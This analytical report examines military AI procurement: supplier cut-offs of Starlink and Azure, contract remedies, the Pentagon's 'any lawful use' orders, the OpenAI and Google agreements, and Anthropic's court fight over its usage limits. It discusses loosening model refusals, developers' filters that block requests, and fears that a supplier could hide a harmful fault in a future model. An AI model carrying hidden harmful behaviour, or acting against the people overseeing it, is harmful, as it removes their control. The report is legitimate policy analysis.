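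Microsoft's withdrawal from the programme was a weak check on surveillance, however, because the unit kept its recordings and apparently had another supplier in mind. Berger also asks where such refusals would end, since a company that objects to the surveillance itself might have to worry about the use of Word and Windows as well. If cut-offs become common, security agencies may avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones, and the companies would then lose what influence they have.

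Microsoft's decision was still easier to defend than the order Reuters attributes to Musk. The company applied an existing rule, hired outside investigators, and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was permitted. But Microsoft itself judged whether the ministry had complied with the contract, and the ministry could reasonably want someone independent to do that. Microsoft now plans closer checks before it signs national security contracts, since a refusal at that stage harms a buyer much less than a cut-off during a war. It also plans periodic reviews when a project or the political situation changes.

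### What a buyer can demand, and what it costs

A buyer can run its own copy of the software. The supplier cannot switch off a copy on a network it cannot reach, as the court found of Anthropic and Claude on closed Pentagon networks. But the supplier also loses the ability to notice abuse, and Microsoft cannot see how customers use software on their own servers. The buyer must pay for the computers, security and engineers. Unit 8200 went to Azure because it did not have enough capacity of its own. A private copy also does not help with a service like Starlink, which depends on the supplier's satellites. Taiwan is developing its own satellite network, partly because its officials distrust Musk's business interests in China, but few countries could afford to do the same.

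With a **frozen, approved version**, the supplier agrees to change nothing without the buyer's consent. For Starlink, the freeze would apply to the coverage map as well as the software, because the Kherson order reportedly changed where terminals worked. Freezing also delays security fixes, so the buyer needs a fast way to approve urgent ones. The supplier will charge for maintaining a version that its other customers no longer use. A freeze doesn't protect the buyer if the supplier ends the service.

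In July 2025 an internal software problem took Starlink down worldwide for several hours, and a Ukrainian commander reported that it had failed along the entire front. Nobody had decided to withhold service. Whether or not an update caused this outage, the natural protection against a bad update is a tested way to return to the previous version, and staff have to rehearse the switch regularly. Going back also restores the old version's faults, and records made with the new version may not open in the old one.

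Using a second supplier can reduce the risk of losing service. Poland uses Starlink alongside other military and commercial satellites. Its foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, said that in peacetime a buyer wants the best product at the best price, but in wartime "you want duplicated systems". If two services each fail on one day in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail together on one day in 10,000. But failures are often not independent. Two American companies may obey the same order from Washington, and two AI tools may run in the same data centre.

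A buyer that keeps a backup service has to pay for both services and train people on both. The backup may also be much worse. In mid-2025 Starlink had more than 7,900 satellites, while its nearest rival, the European service OneWeb, had about 650. Competing language models are closer in quality, but a headquarters will still be slow if its staff first use the backup on the day they lose the main model.

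A contract can give the buyer a right to continued service during a dispute, which requires the supplier to keep the service running until an arbitrator or court decides who is right. Suppliers will ask for more money or refuse to sign, particularly if they could be blamed for what the customer does in the meantime. Such a clause would also have kept the surveillance of Palestinians running on Azure until the dispute was resolved. A narrower version could protect communications and other functions that keep soldiers alive, and let the supplier suspend a specifically banned use after notice and an independent review. No clause would have restored the signal at Kherson within the hour, so this right works best for a buyer that also has a technical fallback.

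In an escrow arrangement, an independent company stores the software and releases it if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt or abandons the product. For an AI model, the deposit must include the weights, and a developer whose weights are worth billions will be reluctant to hand them to anyone. The deposit goes out of date with each new version, and the buyer must prove in advance that its own engineers can get the deposited system running. Escrow works much better when a supplier slowly collapses than when it suddenly refuses service, because the two sides may argue for months about whether the release conditions have been met.

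Copying the data is cheaper than any of these, and the al-Muhtadi recordings show why the contract should require it as well. For the convoy tool, the contract could require a nightly export of routes and reports. The division can test whether its officers could manage with the exported data by turning the tool off without warning on one day of an exercise.

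## The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200 because the Israeli defence ministry had bought cloud services on Microsoft's standard terms. The US government also often buys AI as a commercial product on commercial terms, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). For a frontier model, those terms usually include the developer's usage policy. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided to stop accepting the limits in such policies.

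### Four orders about models

On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) addressed to its senior leaders and commanders. Its aim is an "AI-first" military, and much of it concerns computing power, data, hiring and seven showcase projects. Four of its orders affect who controls a model:

- The under secretary for acquisition must put standard "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days, that is, by 8 July 2026.
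- The department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".
- The Chief Digital and AI Office must arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive requirements that do not come from a statute.

The "any lawful use" order changes only the contract. A model trained to refuse questions about air strikes will keep refusing them after the terms change. The order on usage policies may reach further. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads it as also covering a model's refusals and safety filters. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* suggests that suppliers may need one product for the military and another for everyone else.

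The memorandum also orders programme managers to insist on open interfaces, so that a different company can replace part of a system without the main contractor's help. This order helps the Pentagon without weakening a supplier's safety rules. Such interfaces would have made Claude easier to remove.

### Why the Pentagon wants this

Elected leaders and the officers under them, not suppliers, answer for the use of force. Toh and Mullins recount that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said "the rules and the policies of the United States military" could not rest with one company. A company can also rewrite its policy at any time, and a headquarters that uses models from several suppliers might have to follow several policies in one operation. Starlink's failure around Kherson helps explain why a commander would want to settle any objections before the fighting starts.

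Hegseth's other reason is speed. He described military AI as a race and wrote that the department could not rely on models that are "months or years old". Newer models often make fewer mistakes, so waiting is not necessarily safer. But he also judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", without estimating either risk. That judgment is much easier to defend for software that summarises supply reports than for software that proposes targets.

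The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has been less insistent than the Pentagon. It first proposed a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". Its June 2026 draft retreated from that, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

### What testers can check in 30 days

The 30-day order requires officials to make fast deployment possible, though they can still hold back a bad model. But the AI office must report deployment speed on the showcase projects every month, and Hegseth did not ask for matching figures on the faults that testers find.

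In a month, a team can look for security flaws, run standard sets of questions and compare the new model with the old one on a few thousand saved requests. If reviewers grade 100 answers a day for 30 days and find no serious error, they can be about 95% confident that the model makes fewer than one serious error per 1,000 requests of that kind.

That may still be too many. According to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, users of GenAI.mil sent tens of millions of prompts in its first five months. That is more than 100,000 a day, so one serious error per 1,000 prompts would mean over 100 errors a day, although most would probably concern office work.

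A month is also too short to learn how far staff will come to rely on a model. Some faults appear only when conditions change, as Maven's developers found when the weather changed. Security approval and installation take up part of the 30 days. Testers would have more time if suppliers gave them each model before its public release, and the Pentagon could require this in its contracts.

### What the board can waive

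Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with obstacles in security approvals, contracting and hiring. Some of these checks should probably be removed. When one office has approved a program's security, a second full review by another office may only add delay.

The board cannot waive an act of Congress or the law of war, but many of the Pentagon's safeguards are its own policies, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The board therefore appears able to waive that directive's testing rules and senior reviews, although the directive has its own waiver procedure and Hegseth did not mention it.

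The memorandum sets no criteria for a waiver and does not require the board to publish its decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board, receives the monthly reports on speed, and is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. *Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), a law article, argues that officials are gaining power to waive rules just as the Pentagon loses the purchasing staff who would know when a waiver is safe.

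### A smaller testing office

The Pentagon had already cut its independent check on weapons tests. The armed services run most tests themselves, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress requires, oversees them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times (2025). He said the office did redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year.

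The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of weapon programmes it oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. Staff told GAO that, even with fewer programmes overall, they each had to take on more, or take on programmes in fields they did not know. They thought weapons had become more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults.

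Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reports that former officials said the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer. The office oversees weapon programmes, so it may never review a chatbot on an office network. The cuts matter more when the Pentagon puts AI inside a weapon. The service that wants the weapon also tests it, so an independent second opinion is especially useful.

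### OpenAI's agreement

The Pentagon's large contracts with frontier developers began in the summer of 2025. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported awards of up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The Pentagon had committed only about $2 million to OpenAI, according to a newsletter by Poulson.

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that a lawsuit forced the Pentagon to release. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models, and the Pentagon could share test data and plans with them. The forecasts could give the Pentagon useful warnings, though a company has an obvious interest in which risks it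 emphasises.

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI extended its deal to classified networks, just as the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic for insisting on its own limits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes some of the deal's wording. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but the system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". On surveillance, the February text forbade only "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information".

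Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that forbids the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted that this rules out deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need a separate contract change before they could use its services. Fortune (2026) lists the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. OpenAI has not released the full contract, so The Intercept (2026) could not establish whether this exclusion is binding.

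OpenAI relies on technology as well as contract terms. It runs the models in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its "safety stack" (the filters and monitors around a model), and has security-cleared engineers and safety researchers working alongside the government. The company says this lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses its limits. The 27 February papers include a section called "System Oversight", but the Pentagon blacked out all of it.

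Another released document described models with "minimal refusal rates" that OpenAI would supply. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft and that the final contract does not contain the phrase. Even a rejected draft is evidence of what the Pentagon asked for. Some loosening of refusals is unavoidable, because the consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritise drone strikes, which is ordinary work for a targeting officer. But a buyer cannot tell from a low refusal rate alone whether the model still refuses the requests it should.

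### Google and the eight-company agreements

Google agreed in April to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. The Information reported that the agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post. Reuters could not verify the report, but a source confirmed the "all lawful use" terms to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

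Under the reported text of the agreement, Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". A lawyer could read the last phrase as applying to both uses, which would make mass surveillance acceptable with appropriate oversight. The agreement also gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and Google must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

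Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google replied that it was offering its commercial models on standard industry terms, which it considers a responsible way to support national security (CGTN, 2026).

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put their AI on classified networks. The announcement uses the phrase "lawful operational use" and gives no other terms. Oracle (2026) used the phrase "for lawful use" in its press release.

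The Pentagon says it wants several suppliers to avoid becoming locked in to one. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) points out that having several also weakens every supplier's limits. If one company's model refuses a task, staff can give it to another's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted.

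### Which limits bind

Many of the published limits depend on rules that the Pentagon writes itself. OpenAI's weapons term applies only where law or policy "requires human control", and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike. So the term may forbid very little that the directive allows.

OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen its limits. The published text supports this best for the directive's testing rules, because it cites the version of 25 January 2023, whereas it mentions "Department policy" without a date. If the Pentagon weakened the testing rules, or its new board waived them, OpenAI could argue that its contract still required the old tests.

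| Limit | Does it go beyond existing rules? | Who applies it first? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no independent direction of autonomous weapons where rules require human control | Hardly | The Pentagon |
| OpenAI: tests under the 2023 weapons directive | Only if the Pentagon loosens or waives the directive | The Pentagon |
| OpenAI: no deliberate tracking of Americans, even with bought data | Yes | The Pentagon, though OpenAI's monitors may notice a breach |
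| OpenAI: cloud use only, with OpenAI's filters | Yes | OpenAI |
| Google: "should not be used for" mass surveillance or certain autonomous weapons | Unclear | The Pentagon |
| Eight companies: "lawful operational use" | No | The Pentagon |

If OpenAI thought a use broke the contract and the Pentagon's lawyers disagreed, the use would probably continue while they argued. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and can claim money later. Tillipman notes that the AI deals may instead be "other transaction" agreements, which are flexible contracts outside the standard purchasing rules. Anthropic's 2025 award was one. Under such an agreement, a supplier has only the remedies it negotiated, which the public cannot see.

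OpenAI says it could terminate the contract after a breach, but by then the Pentagon would already have used the system in the disputed way. The Pentagon might also refuse to stop using the technology. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration was prepared to use "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

A filter can stop a use before it happens, so OpenAI's control of its filters may be its most valuable protection. But the contract language OpenAI has published does not specify what happens when a filter blocks something lawful. Altman told employees that he hoped the quality of the models would keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them". That quality gives OpenAI some influence as long as its models are clearly better than the alternatives.

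### Buying data about Americans

Suppose an office that protects military bases buys a year of phone-location records on two million people who live nearby. It asks a language model to find anyone whose movements suggest contact with a foreign spy, and to write a profile of each person it finds. At ten minutes per person, an analyst would need about 167 years of full-time work to go through the records, while the model could do it in days.

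Current law leaves much of this open. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company. The court did not decide whether an agency needs a warrant to buy similar data from a broker. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it did not think it needed one. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 mainly governs interception and compelled access to records, and does little to restrict purchases from a willing seller. The House passed a bill in 2024 to restrict such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended.

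Other laws would apply to parts of the project. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the keeping of records on how Americans exercise their right to free speech, so profiles that noted who had attended a protest could be unlawful. The Posse Comitatus Act limits the military's role in domestic law enforcement. Neither law clearly forbids the office from buying the location data and searching it for spies.

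Under a bare "any lawful use" clause, the office could therefore go ahead if the Pentagon's lawyers approved. OpenAI's February wording might not have stopped it either. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reported that the wording covered only "private information", which left out data bought from brokers.

The March wording is an improvement because it explicitly mentions bought data. A request for profiles of individual Americans looks like the deliberate tracking that the wording forbids. The office might answer that it was looking for foreign spies and that any information about Americans was incidental. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" leaves room for this argument, because the contract wording OpenAI has published does not define domestic surveillance. The argument would be weak if the model produced profiles of named Americans, but stronger if it read everyone's records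 and reported only suspected foreign agents.

The office could also turn to Google's model, which has no publicly known ban on bought data comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI's limit would then keep its own model out of the project but would not stop the surveillance. A law against buying such data would bind the office whichever model it used.

### The June directive

On 5 June Donald Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that also ordered the overdue update of the autonomous weapons directive. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on. This should prevent a company from changing the convoy tool's model overnight without the military's agreement. It would also protect users against a sudden cut-off like the one around Kherson.

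OpenAI's filters may conflict with this requirement. A filter that blocks a request prevents one use of the system, and an update to the filter might count as a material change. OpenAI could argue that the Pentagon approved the arrangement when it signed the contract. An agreed procedure for approving filter updates would avoid most of the problem.

As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too, so it could affect a developer whose model is part of another company's product. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, which they must report to two of the president's advisers. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how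 the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is a little narrower, because it does not mention usage policies. A company that negotiated a limit openly before signing would have a better defence than one that blocked a system during an operation.

The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use at every level. It requires systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". It does not require a person to approve each use of force and sets no minimum time for reviewers to examine a target, so a headquarters could comply and still rush its officers through a target list.

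The memorandum is more favourable to testing than Hegseth's. It orders standard testing methods within 120 days and plans for a national-security test range. It also bans "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but the ban adds no protection for the bought location data if the purchase is lawful. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) called the memorandum's assurances on civil liberties "lip service".

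Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in the assessment published with Horowitz that the memorandum leaves open whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what "lawful" means. Nguyen wants Congress to write the limits into law. Until it does, the Pentagon's lawyers will usually be the first to decide whether a use is lawful.

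The Pentagon can require suppliers to provide substantial evidence about their models. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on 20 October the Pentagon's head of contracting policy issued templates to enforce Trump's rules against ideological bias in language models. Buyers must obtain enough information to judge whether a model complies, and can require the supplier to provide it under the contract. They could ask in the same way how often a model misreads an intelligence report, or what changed since the last version.

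Congress may find it harder to get such information. An executive order of 20 November requires federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, according to Crowell & Moring. If officials decide that executive privilege protects a communication, the contractor must withhold it. If a committee wanted to compare OpenAI's secret terms with Google's, the companies as well as the Pentagon could therefore refuse to provide them.

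## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

OpenAI and Google accepted the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use", with some limits. Anthropic refused to permit two uses of Claude, and in early 2026 the government tried to shut it out of all federal and defence work. Anthropic sued in two courts. A judge in San Francisco ruled for the company in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September.

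### From security clearance to ultimatum

The Pentagon worked under Anthropic's usage limits for some time before objecting to them. The Pentagon's security agency vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The military policy had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

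The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. The emails were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

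At a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said, by Michael's account, that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. Anthropic may have thought of this as flexibility, but Michael later described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, and the government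 did not dispute it.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Donald Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would stop those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

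The paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two supply-chain laws and a third threat

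The Pentagon relied on two laws that Congress wrote to protect government computers from sabotage. The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that the globalisation of the computer industry had exposed military networks to attack. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives agency heads a similar power over information technology.

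Both laws require the official to determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. They differ in a few words of their definitions and in procedure.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
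| Main safeguard | The secretary consults officials and explains the decision to Congress | The supplier gets notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent security need justifies a delay |
| Who reviews it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation set aside on 27 August | Exclusion upheld on 25 September |

Anthropic therefore had to sue twice, filing both cases on 9 March. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) stressed that the two designations rest on different legal authority. As a result, one could be struck down while the other stayed in force.

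By contrast, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government make companies accept defence orders and put them ahead of other work. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use it, so no court has decided whether the Act could force a developer to supply a model without its usual terms. Making Anthropic hand over an existing model would be a fairly ordinary use of such a law, much more so than making it train a new model with different values.

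Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, thought the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. A company can be both, because a supplier can do the most harm when the military depends on it. But if Hegseth had seriously feared sabotage, it would have been strange to force Anthropic to keep supplying software.

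### The Pentagon's case

An officer planning an operation needs to know in advance which tools will work. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, but the Pentagon worried that it might one day. A ship's captain under a sudden mass attack could not wait to reach someone at a software company before letting a system fire by itself. The captain and the elected leaders above them, not Amodei, are accountable for that decision.

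The Pentagon could also point to an incident during a military operation, when an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in conversation with one of the Pentagon's software vendors. The government's papers do not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Anthropic took no action to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the sanctions that the company had no objection to it. A commander who had heard only about the executive's questions would still have had reason to look for another supplier.

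Michael's broader argument was about trust. Nobody can fully inspect a large AI model, so a buyer depends partly on the good faith of the people who trained it. He wrote that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Thayer (2026) made a calmer version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but sees a problem when a company supplies software that missions depend on and "reserves control over lawful military uses" of it.

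This is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to treat a refusal as a kind of sabotage, because a supplier that puts its limits in a contract gives the buyer time to plan around them.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on technical grounds. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them and that a mistake could have grave consequences. In an email of 15 January, he wrote that the proposed limits were based on Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise.

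A better model could make this objection obsolete, and the Pentagon could test the claim for itself. Its directive already requires realistic trials and two senior reviews for most autonomous weapons that attack people. Anthropic's limit would therefore matter most if officials waived those checks or carried them out badly. No frontier model was publicly known to be in an autonomous weapon yet, so the two sides were mostly arguing about who would later decide whether to use one that way.

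Anthropic's main complaint about surveillance was that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and Congress had not written existing law with this in mind. For example, the law on bought phone-location records is unsettled. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better engineering could fix that, but it would make the legal gap more serious because a more capable model is better at surveillance.

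Anthropic declined to sell its own product for two purposes and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. It was not trying to set rules for other suppliers. A company is poorly placed to do that, and only Congress can close the gap in the law for all of them.

Former service secretaries, retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic in briefs to the D.C. Circuit. Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the government.

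### What the California judge decided

Lin suspended the sanctions challenged in her court with a preliminary order on 26 March and gave her main ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair procedure and misused § 3252.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the sanctions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the sanctions. Much of the evidence came from the officials themselves. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" raised the risk.

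The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin did not accept this. The two limits had been in place for two years without any recorded security concern, and officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after the talks became public. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If so, accepting Hegseth's term on 27 February would not have removed the danger, which made it hard to believe that the refusal alone had caused the sanctions.

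At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop a company criticising the president. The government's lawyer would not give a yes or no answer.

**Due process.** Anthropic knew the Pentagon disliked its terms, but had no chance to respond before the government publicly barred it. It learned the factual basis for the § 3252 designation only through the lawsuit. Lin thought an earlier exchange could have changed the outcome, because Michael's memorandum rested on a misunderstanding of the technology that Anthropic could easily have corrected.

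Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, under which a supplier does not become an "adversary" by stubbornly and openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped the safeguards that Congress required instead of a hearing. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but neither his file nor his letters to Congress discussed any alternatives. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael provided it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

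The government conceded that no statute authorised the order to every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic. Before Lin suspended the order, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the sanctions. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

Anthropic did not win on every point. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She also left the government's ordinary buying powers intact, so the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes and may lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. The ruling does not stop officials from requiring the next company to accept "any lawful use".

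### Whether Anthropic could interfere

The Pentagon's account of the danger changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of government business said in sworn statements that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon or a main contractor has installed it. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from new versions. The government eventually told Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern".

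Lin could therefore treat it as undisputed that Anthropic could not see into, change or switch off the installed model, and that the company's usage policy was "a purely contractual limit".

That limit does little by itself. If the division in the convoy case connected its tool to armed drones and let them attack every position on the list without an officer's approval, it would break the ban on lethal autonomous warfare. But if the tool ran on a closed network, nobody at Anthropic would see the breach, and the company could not stop the drones. It might hear about the attacks months later from a contractor or a newspaper, and could then sue or decline to supply the next model. SpaceX and Microsoft had far more immediate power over Starlink and Azure.

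A contractual limit can still have an effect. A contractor's engineers may refuse to build the connection if it would put their employer in breach, and government lawyers may advise against it. This presumably explains why the Pentagon fought so hard over contract wording that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means.

Lin's finding covers the usage policy, but Anthropic also shapes Claude through training. The D.C. Circuit majority gave that training much more weight. Judge Gregory Katsas described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles, which it calls a constitution, and to refuse some tasks outright, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. Because the effects of that training stay in the weights, the model in the convoy case might refuse to pick targets for the drones even though nobody at Anthropic knew about the request.

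There is little public evidence that built-in restrictions have hampered the military. Katsas relied on occasions when they had blocked government users, but the incident the government repeatedly cited to Lin was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency. Anthropic said that, apart from the argument over terms, it had received only praise from government customers for Claude's performance, and the government did not contradict this.

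The remaining fear was that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version and does so only after testing it. Testers give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. She added that the same fear applies to every developer, since nobody can fully inspect the models they sell.

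Lin's answer is a convincing reason not to single out Anthropic, but it should reassure a commander less. The government offered no evidence that its tests would miss a hidden fault, so Lin had no reason to doubt them, but the lack of evidence does not show how good the tests are.

The Pentagon's choice of OpenAI as the replacement is also hard to reconcile with a fear of technical interference, because OpenAI's filters can block a military request in real time, which Anthropic could not do.

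### The D.C. Circuit sides with the Pentagon

On 11 March Anthropic asked the appeals court to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while the case went on. On 8 April three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but thought it mainly financial. The United States was then at war with Iran, and the judges weighed Anthropic's harm against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

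In a decision of this kind, judges weigh the harm each side would suffer while it waits, and they did not settle who was right. They agreed to hear the case quickly. But the refusal allowed the 180-day removal of Claude to continue, so the Pentagon would have replaced much of it by the time of a final ruling, whichever side won.

At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", and Katsas said it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach".

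The judges split the same way on 25 September, when Katsas and Rao upheld the exclusion and Henderson dissented. The majority thought that the restrictions in Claude and the recent argument over its use in an operation had left the Pentagon uncertain "whether Claude would perform as needed and intended", and that this uncertainty was enough for a risk under § 4713.

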